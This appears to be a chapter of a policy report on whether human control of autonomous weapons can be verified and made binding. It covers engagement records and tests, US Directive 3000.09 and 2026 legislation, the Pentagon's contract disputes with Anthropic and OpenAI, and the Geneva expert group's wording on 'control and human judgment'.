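Arms inspectors have traditionally measured physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. It argues that AI has no equivalent test, because researchers cannot yet interpret the inner workings of neural networks well enough to convince all experts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that an inspector at a data centre would find no physical trace of whether a computation was permitted.

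A loitering munition needs a camera, a processor, a radio and software that recognises vehicles, whether or not it waits for an operator's approval before attacking. An inspector who takes one apart may therefore find that the only difference is a single software setting. The inspector could check that setting without understanding the whole neural network, since the instruction that holds fire until approval arrives could be ordinary, readable code, but the owner could load another version soon after the inspection.

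Few armed forces would accept continuous checks on the software of every drone, because anyone who can read the code may also learn how to jam or deceive the weapon. Such checks might in principle verify human control, but without them, outsiders will probably learn more from evidence about how a state tests and uses its weapons than from inspecting the weapons.

### Records, tests, limits and inquiries

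A control station could keep a sealed record of every engagement. When the software proposes a target, the station would save what the operator saw, the software version, the decision and the time. It would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send only the hash to an outside body, which would learn nothing about the operation. If an inquiry later obtained the file, it could recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the outside body holds to check whether anyone had edited the file.

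A hash cannot prove that the original record was honest or complete. An inquiry could look for missing records by comparing their number with the number of munitions the unit used. A drone that strikes after losing its link will destroy its own record, although the station would still hold the drone's orders, target profile and last contact. The state could also refuse to hand over its files. Better records would still help investigators who get access. In the Patriot cases, the Defense Science Board often had too little data to establish the exact causes, even though it was investigating its own country's forces.

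Realistic tests would show how a weapon and its crew perform together. The ICRC supported a July 2026 draft that required testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Past tests have often been too easy. Ding reports that crews testing the type of combat system used on the Vincennes could roughly predict when and from where mock attacks would come. Hawley found that Patriot crews still made errors like those of 2003 when a test departed from its script. A serious test would include jamming, decoys, civilians and wrong recommendations, and use ordinary crews who did not know what was coming. Governments could publish the pass mark and the result without revealing the code.

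States could also declare how large an area each type of weapon may search and for how long. Such limits are much easier to test than a duty of "context-appropriate" control. If a government has declared a limit of 30 minutes and 5 kilometres, radar tracks, videos and wreckage may reveal that a drone flew for two hours or struck far outside its area. Some limits could be physical, such as a battery too small for a longer flight. But declaring limits gives an enemy useful information, and compliance with them does not show whether anyone approved a strike.

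After a strike goes wrong, an inquiry can reconstruct how much control people had. The British inquiry into the Tornado is a good model. The Ministry of Defence says that its investigators worked in parallel with the US Army, shared information openly, and had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. They examined the software's criteria, the crew's training and the missing communications as well as the decision to fire. However, the victims were allied airmen, and such cooperation is rare when an enemy's drone strikes a village.

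Inquiries can also fail to examine a system's developers. The 153-page official American report on the Vincennes, by Ding's count, refers to the captain more than 70 times but never to the company that developed the combat system. If ministers want to count programmers' work as part of human control, inquiries need the power to question programmers too.

### Whether a rule needs inspectors

Sceptics argue that a rule nobody can check is worthless or even harmful, because honest states would give up a military advantage while dishonest ones secretly removed the human approval step. Heavy jamming would increase the temptation to remove it. Weapons treaties offer some support for this argument. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the treaty on biological weapons has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it.

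Most of the law of war works without inspectors, and a duty of human control could do the same in armed forces that take law seriously. No inspector checks a commander's judgement about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, but the rule of proportionality is still binding and influences behaviour through training, military lawyers, orders, courts martial and sometimes international trials. Under a duty of human control, engineers would have to design a step for human approval, officers would learn to use it, and a soldier ordered to disable it would know that the order was unlawful. Even a treaty that allows inspections doesn't guarantee that they happen. No state has ever used the chemical weapons treaty's procedure for demanding an inspection of another state.

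A rule can bind without inspection, as the reply says, but the comparison with proportionality understates how hard it is to detect violations of human control. When soldiers shoot prisoners, there are bodies and often witnesses, and the victims' side can usually tell that something unlawful happened. A drone strike leaves no comparable sign of whether a human approved it, so even the enemy, who has the strongest reason to complain, may not notice a violation.

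There is a case for choosing rules whose violation leaves evidence. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would be hard to enforce in a single case, because the attacker could claim that an operator had chosen the victim. That claim would be much less believable after repeated attacks in places where jamming had cut every link to operators. Limits on area and duration are even easier to check.

A treaty could also make record-keeping a separate duty. A state would then break the treaty if it could not produce an intact record of who approved a strike, or of who launched the drone and within what limits. An investigator would not have to prove that the drone had chosen its own target.

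## Directives, statutes and supplier contracts inside states

A directive, a statute or a supplier's contract can require a government to record its strikes or to limit where a weapon may search, even without a treaty. The United States has tried all three, which differ mainly in who can undo them.

### A rule the Pentagon wrote for itself

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, replaced it in January 2023 with the current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Both versions bind the whole department, from the engineers who design a weapon to the commanders who use it.

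The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a "human in the loop", though people often take it for a promise that a human will approve every strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision, which added neither rule. Senior officials decide what the directive's flexible standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", means for each new weapon.

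The directive's exclusions include mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 text, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. That exclusion would probably cover a stand-alone program that only recommends targets to a headquarters, however much the headquarters relied on it.

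### Two approvals for a radar-hunting drone

The radar-hunting drone needs senior review, so the service that wants it sends a request to the Pentagon's policy office. Three people must approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. Before any unit receives the drone, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

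At the first approval, officials judge only a design and some plans. They must verify that the design meets the directive's standards on human judgement and on the time and area of attacks. They must also check how the design and the plan for using it address risks to people and objects that are not targets. Government lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

By the second approval, tests must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Crews must have adequate training, someone must be monitoring for changes in the drone's data or surroundings that could make it fail, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

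A working group set up in 2023 helps the officials with this work. Its members, who must all work for the federal government, come from the offices responsible for law, testing, AI, acquisition and military planning. The group can advise a service on whether a weapon needs review, but it does not make the decision.

The drone needs both approvals again if engineers change its software or intended targets so much that it "substantially" differs from the approved version. An update that made it look for people carrying rifles would presumably require new approvals. It is harder to tell whether smaller changes would, and the department itself decides which ones are substantial.

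Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at equipment.
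- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as electronic jamming against equipment.

Department policy bars commanders from using a weapon approved for one of these roles for anything else without senior approval. A ship's captain, for example, could not decide alone to use an anti-missile gun as an autonomous weapon against a harbour town.

### What changed between the two versions

Garamone (2023), writing for the department's own news service in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the core of the directive remained unchanged. That is mostly fair, since the 2023 version kept the two-stage review and the phrase about human judgment. But it made some rules stricter. The older text required a weapon to finish its attacks within an intended time, and the newer one adds an intended area. It also requires reviewers to consider risks to non-targets and applies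 the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Other changes gave the armed forces more freedom. The exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles was new, as was one for networked defences in which the gun is located away from the base it protects. In 2023 the department also replaced its 2012 promise that testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected with a promise of "sufficient confidence". The new promise is more honest, because nobody can guarantee that complex software will never fail, but it is also easier to keep.

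The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications failed, for example because of jamming, the weapon would not pick a target no authorised person had selected. The 2023 version omits this sentence. The legal difference may be small, because a drone built to choose a new target after losing its link would still have an autonomous mode and so would still need senior review. But engineers no longer have that explicit statement of what the weapon must not do, and the answer now depends on how officials classify the weapon and whether three of them approve it.

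Congress did not vote on any of these changes. One deputy secretary signed the rule and another replaced it.

### Waivers nobody outside could count

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires the military services to have lawyers review every autonomous weapon they buy or modify. A waiver can now apparently remove the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete, but not the legal review itself. The 2023 version also lets any one of four officials request a waiver, whereas the 2012 version named three officials together.

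It is unclear how often the department has used these procedures. In 2019 a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that did. The first possibility could have an innocent explanation, because most American weapons at that time were semi-autonomous or defended ships and bases, and the directive's drafters had deliberately excluded those. But Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any system had gone through the review, an official would not comment on individual weapons.

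There is also evidence that the department does not always follow its own rules on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a study of Pentagon AI projects, including some for recognising targets or seeing through camouflage. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, says officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. This does not show that anyone fielded an autonomous weapon without approval, but it matters because Directive 3000.09 relies on the same principles for responsible AI, and because it took an outside investigator to reveal the lapses.

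### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive but gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, only brief guidance on its content. The new text must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit a general policy of faster adoption, use of commercial technology, assurance and accountability.

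The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, but it requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An officer might satisfy that definition by correcting a drone's target profile after noticing that it had hit the wrong truck. The memorandum leaves Hegseth free to keep or remove the older standard, so it doesn't show that Trump wanted him to drop it.

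A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a quick revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He had not heard back when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported on the dispute later that month.

A defence official, citing Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS that the armed forces have never used autonomous capabilities without a human operator in the loop. The directive contains no such rule, so the assurance, taken at face value, is considerably stronger than the document the official cited for it. The official may have meant only that some person always decides to use the weapon, but that would also be true of a landmine, since someone decides to lay it.

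Horowitz was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That expectation is sensible, because an unreliable drone endangers its own side first, but insisting on reliability is a weaker safeguard against a reliable drone that finds and attacks people without anyone choosing them.

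The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without releasing it. Either way, the episode shows how weakly a directive binds the government that wrote it. The president reopened the rule with one sentence, and the memorandum's closing provisions state that it gives nobody a right enforceable in court.

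The same memorandum replaced Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Other nuclear policies may well contain the same rule, but Trump was able to withdraw the guidance on his own, 19 months after Biden's officials issued it.

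### What Congress has enacted

A president cannot withdraw a statute in this way. In December 2024, a month after Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over nuclear weapons, Congress declared it American policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions.

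This statutory provision is firmer than the Lima statement in one respect, because only another act of Congress can remove it. However, it is still a declaration of policy and contains no penalty. It protects the human steps between a president's order and a launch, but does not regulate the software that might lead a president to give the order, so a false computer warning could still result in a launch even if every protected step were followed.

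For conventional weapons, Congress has mostly legislated reporting requirements. Section 251 of the 2024 act requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act extended those reports to legal reviews. Because outsiders could not count waivers of the directive, the 2026 act also included a provision titled *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. It requires the secretary to notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

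The drafters anticipated a rewrite, since the duty to notify Congress covers waivers under "any successor directive". But if Hegseth exempted more weapons from senior review, those weapons would no longer need waivers, and Congress would receive fewer notices even as controls loosened. The committees would learn of the new exemptions under the separate duty to report changes, but could stop them only by passing a law or withholding money.

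### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress responded to the January and June changes in Pentagon policy with bills that would set rules for the weapons themselves. On 8 June, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate to impose design and safety requirements on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. The bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed got furthest, because the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of it into the committee's draft of the annual defence authorization act. Congress almost always passes that act, and the Institute for Law & AI calls it one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy.

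The committee finished its draft on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the draft would write the existing review process into law, so a deputy secretary could no longer abolish it with a signature. The draft would also specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, send operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would also prohibit using these technologies to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

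On its face this is stricter than the directive. If a radar-hunting drone keeps searching after the enemy jams its link, nobody can supervise or stop it, so it would have difficulty meeting the first two requirements. The drone's makers might answer that it allows supervision whenever the link works. Courts or Pentagon lawyers would have to choose between those readings, and the lawyers would probably decide first. The requirement to keep records would help an inquiry under either reading.

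The draft would still have allowed autonomous weapons in the armed forces. The same senators urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. For testing, they would have relied on an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds. NOTUS noted that the text still did not describe what human judgment would look like in planning an attack.

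The House of Representatives deferred more to the Pentagon. Its bill, passed on 22 July, would have required the Pentagon to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text drawing on both bills, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber had published its own version that day. The rules on human judgment will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a text that includes them and the president signs it.

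The case against legislating in detail is reasonable. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months, and Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. It may be better to enact only the parts that should not change with the technology and leave the rest to the directive. Horowitz, who does not object to updating the directive, thinks Congress could usefully write into law the central role of humans in decisions to use force.

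Even a clear American statute would have limits. Presidents of both parties have claimed that Congress cannot dictate how they command forces in war, and American courts are reluctant to settle such disputes. Other states, such as Britain or Iran, could not enforce the statute either. But officials would have to comply with it until Congress changed it, whereas they must comply with the directive only until someone in the department signs a new one. A soldier could also cite the statute when refusing an order.

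### Statutes in other countries

Laws outside the United States have done little to make human control of autonomous weapons binding. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires human oversight of many civilian systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, which it leaves to national governments. In 2018 Belgium's parliament passed a resolution against fully autonomous weapons, but the resolution does not have the force of a statute.

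A parliament can turn a commitment on weapons into law, as Britain's did with cluster munitions. The Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010 makes it a crime to use, make or possess them, so a defence minister cannot reintroduce them by announcing a new policy. The act implemented a treaty Britain had already signed. Parliament could pass a similar law on autonomous weapons without a treaty, but it would first need to define them, and British ministers have declined to adopt a definition for domestic policy.

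### Anthropic's two conditions

The third route, supplier contracts, does not depend on a legislature or a ministry. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to four AI developers, including Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms did not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

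On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to change its contract accordingly, but the company refused to drop the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. His objection was narrower than the campaigners' and would weaken as the models improved.

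Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said publicly during the dispute that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore had no stated disagreement about what the Pentagon planned to do, but the department would not sign an agreement to that effect. It had a possible reason other than bad faith, because a signed restriction would give a company a say over future military plans.

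In February and March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The label allows the government to exclude a supplier from contracts as a danger to security. Liang calls the actions against Anthropic unprecedented. The armed forces were reportedly still using Claude, which according to NOTUS helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. This use would not necessarily have broken either condition if people approved the targets. Early in the same war American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restriction, the restriction would not have applied to that strike if a human approved it.

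### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

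The government's argument has some force, because an AI company may be able to update a model, change what it refuses to do or cut off access after delivery, whereas a missile's maker cannot change how it flies. An officer planning an operation needs to know that none of this will happen partway through. But the argument applies to almost any company that maintains its own software, including those that accept every term the Pentagon wants. It does not show that a supplier that discloses its limits in advance is more dangerous than one that keeps the same technical powers and discloses nothing.

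Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make its conditions binding on the Pentagon. The California ruling protects a company from punishment for what it says about the use of its products, but it presumably does not oblige the government to buy from that company or accept its terms. American agencies can also generally end a contract for their own convenience. A restriction in a supply contract therefore binds the buyer while the contract runs, but the buyer can escape it by switching suppliers.

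### The terms OpenAI accepted

At the end of February the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but that the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

That last condition makes the clause depend on rules the Pentagon writes. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to control each strike, the clause would probably not stop an OpenAI model from guiding the radar-hunting drone once the three officials had approved it. OpenAI has said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. This protects against the rewrite Trump ordered, but it keeps in place a standard that was already permissive.

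OpenAI's technical arrangements may restrict the Pentagon more than the wording of its contract does. The company said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with its own safeguards running and its cleared staff involved. A drone out of radio range could not use a model hosted in the cloud. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to accept a limit on what it could do with a model, whereas OpenAI accepted a broad permission and relied on these delivery arrangements to limit use.

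The June memorandum puts pressure on both approaches. Trump told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Safeguards that a supplier operates itself could conflict with this requirement. Agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the president's advisers. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic case.

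The memorandum's wording targets a company's power to interfere with a system. A written restriction that the company has no technical means to enforce gives it no such power, so the memorandum may not forbid one. Hegseth's January order rules out such restrictions much more clearly, because a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" cannot also prohibit some lawful uses.

### Whether a supplier should set the limits

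The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. In the memorandum, Trump bases public trust in the armed forces on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process through civilian leaders to the soldiers who carry out a mission. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If each supplier set its own conditions, the country's rules on the use of force would depend on which company had won the latest contract. Executives with no military responsibility could then decide, in the middle of a war, what counted as a fully autonomous weapon.

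This is a strong objection to giving companies the final say. It is less persuasive against Anthropic's conditions, because a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose does not stop the government from pursuing that purpose. The Pentagon could build its own model or use a competitor's, as it did. Companies refuse business for many reasons, and the law does not usually treat refusal as an attempt to govern.

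The appeal to elected authority also supports a role for Congress, which the administration might not welcome. Congress is elected too, and the Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces. But "any lawful use" allows whatever the law does not prohibit, and American law contains very little on human control of conventional weapons beyond the general rules of armed conflict. The only detailed limits are in a directive that appointed officials wrote and can rewrite. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Someone who trusts the administration more than EPIC does could still want Congress to define lawful use before suppliers agree to allow every lawful use.

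Supplier conditions are also a poor substitute for law, even when the government accepts them. A company working with classified systems may not learn how an operation used its model, and if it suspects a breach, its main remedy is to stop supplying the customer. A company can also change its policy without anyone's permission, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles.

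## How the Geneva text on human control changed from draft to final report

In September 2026, the expert group in Geneva adopted a final report that calls for "control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons. Because many governments agreed on the text, it is harder to change than a directive that a defence ministry can rewrite itself or principles that a company can withdraw. The report is not binding, but it could become the basis of a treaty, which helps to explain why delegates argued over single words in it.

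### Eleven principles and a mandate

In 2013 the parties to the Convention agreed to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch. These began in 2014, and the formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. "Human-machine interaction" should ensure that their use is lawful, but it may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life, and none of the principles requires anyone to control a weapon after launch.

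The group's 2023 report went a little further. It concluded that "control" was needed to uphold compliance with the law, but did not call it "human control". It also said states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. That November the parties told the group to draw up elements of an instrument by the end of 2026.

### The clause in December 2025

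The drafts of November 2024 and May 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Belgium later reminded the group that this wording was already a concession, because Belgium and many others had first asked for meaningful human control. In May 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether control has to be direct, and Human Rights Watch (2025) addressed that question in its reply.

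The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 states that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. It adds that states "should" ensure it through measures that include these:

- Command: the weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, a human assesses the legal obligations, and ethical considerations receive due regard.
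- Effects: the users can anticipate and control what the weapon does, for example by limiting its types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements.
- Mission: the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Deactivation: someone can switch the weapon off in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- Place and target: the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

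An earlier version also instructed states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to their users. The December draft omitted this, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for it to be restored. By July it was back in the text, in a different paragraph.

### Restating the law or adding a duty

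A clause like this can restate existing law or add a duty. Suppose an air force launches a radar-hunting drone that nobody can recall, and it destroys one military radar without harming civilians. The air force has complied with a clause that only restates the law, as long as the commander respected distinction, proportionality and precautions. But if the clause adds a duty to keep some means of stopping the weapon, the air force violated that duty at launch, regardless of what the drone hit.

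On 1 September 2026, the second day of the group's last session, Australia said that control and human judgement are "not a distinct legal obligation" but a means of complying with humanitarian law. Israel likewise said they are not a rule in themselves. Denmark agreed that the law contains no explicit rule of this kind, but thought that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement. These statements come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that regularly turns the abbreviation LAWS into "laws".

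The ICRC said that existing law already requires people to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons, and it did not claim to be adding a rule either. But it inferred that every measure in the clause is required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Australia would not accept wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Belgium wanted the text to go beyond restating the law and spell out what human control involves for these weapons.

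So two governments could both call the clause a restatement and still disagree about whether a particular drone was lawful. A detailed restatement would narrow that disagreement and give a commander less room to argue that the old rules did not cover software.

### Two words change places

The chair circulated a new rolling text on 5 June and included it in a draft final report on 7 July. In the July draft, as China quoted it, "human judgment and control" were needed to uphold compliance with international law. The words "context-appropriate" no longer preceded the phrase. According to Norway, the draft also made clear that the phrase did not necessarily mean constant direct human control.

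On 11 August the chair suggested reversing the order, to "control and human judgment", which made it clear that "human" described only "judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an armed force within the law.

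Pakistan objected that people always impose the limits on a weapon, and that the new order "invites the reading that control is something that systems might apply". The concern was reasonable, since Finland's delegate argued the same afternoon that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack when it was too late for a human to do so.

The chair's next sentence, which was more contentious, allowed humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with the law. Israel thought this might require a human determination for each use, which it said the law does not demand. Pakistan worried that the text required too little, because a state could satisfy the paragraph by making a forecast in good faith before launch, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed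 out that the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I may require a commander to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

Ireland proposed that humans must also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". This was the closest the discussion came to adding a duty. Suppose an ambulance parks beside the radar after launch. A commander who had made a careful forecast would satisfy the chair's sentence, but might not satisfy Ireland's if jamming had left nobody able to call off the drone.

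Singapore replied that Ireland's wording would be impossible to apply to air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as requiring that someone be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at any moment when the law requires one. An air-defence gun could meet this requirement as long as the law required no new judgement in the last few seconds. The radar-hunting drone would have more difficulty because it may search for two hours.

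The final report kept the reversed order. The chair presented it to a preparatory meeting a week after the session. According to his description in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them.

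### The measures in paragraph 36

In the July draft, paragraph 36 contained the general requirement and four specific measures, lettered (a) to (d). The ICRC asked governments to keep that level of detail. In August, the chair suggested spreading the same material over several paragraphs and moving the measures to paragraph 38. After further cuts, the measures were back in paragraph 36 by the last evening, but with different letters.

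Measure (a) covered the chain of command and the human assessment. The United States wanted that assessment to address the weapon's expected effects, including civilian deaths and damage, instead of legal obligations. This wording is more concrete and arguably more useful to an officer planning a strike, but it would omit the statement that a human must assess what the law requires.

Measure (b) required that the people responsible "can" limit the weapon's effects. The ICRC accepted the word because users need the ability to impose limits, even if they do not use it every time. The Americans called "can" too weak, since humans must actually limit the effects when the law requires it. They considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. How much a commander must do under each would depend on what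 is feasible.

Delegates also disagreed about the list of limits in (b). The chair had removed the limit on the number of engagements, which Denmark welcomed. Norway and Nigeria wanted it restored, and Norway called capping the number of attacks allowed before a new authorisation "a very practical way" to keep results in line with the commander's intentions. China wanted to keep only the limit on types of targets, because it found the references to scale, duration and area too restrictive.

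Measure (c) would stop a weapon from substantially changing its mission unless a human made or authorised the change. Belgium pointed out that "a human" could be an employee of the manufacturer, and asked that it be someone operating the system. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that break humanitarian law, which would have let software alter a mission within limits that people had set in advance.

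Measure (d) required that someone be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner. The United States objected that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed neutralising a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose, a formula taken from the Convention's protocol on mines. It also proposed a new measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack where feasible, partly to answer Ireland's concern about long delays between a human's judgement and the strike. In the case of the radar hunter, "where feasible" would let an air force argue that jamming had made recall infeasible.

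### Which weapons paragraph 25 covers

Paragraph 25 specifies which weapons the report covers. The December draft described them as systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. On 31 August the chair suggested describing them as components that operate together "to" do these things. Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more closely to those functions. Britain, Norway and Japan wanted "can" back, according to the United Nations transcript of the next morning's debate.

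The group settled on the wording "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, the chair said the group had considered, but not adopted, wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. A government therefore cannot exempt a drone from the paragraph by describing it as a surveillance aircraft whose attack mode is secondary.

Paragraph 25 excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined its specific target or "specific group of targets". Read broadly, that exception could have covered nearly every system, since "enemy radars" is also a group. The chair explained that the phrase means a grouping that people have identified, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. Norway had given the example of "that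 convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" and contrasted it with three enemy fighters in different parts of a battlefield.

For the radar-hunting drone, this draws the line in nearly the same place as the American directive, between targeting any radar of a given model and targeting the radars of a particular battery.

Some delegates thought a weapon should not be excluded just because a human had chosen the target. Brazil and Norway wanted the human to determine the circumstances of the engagement too, so that an old decision could not cover an attack in a changed situation. Singapore answered that nobody can determine future circumstances, only anticipate them. China worried that a condition about the moment of engagement would bring in weapons that nobody regards as autonomous, such as the passively triggered devices that armies have used since the First World War. When the chair recorded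 the group's understanding, he mentioned who determines the targets but not when.

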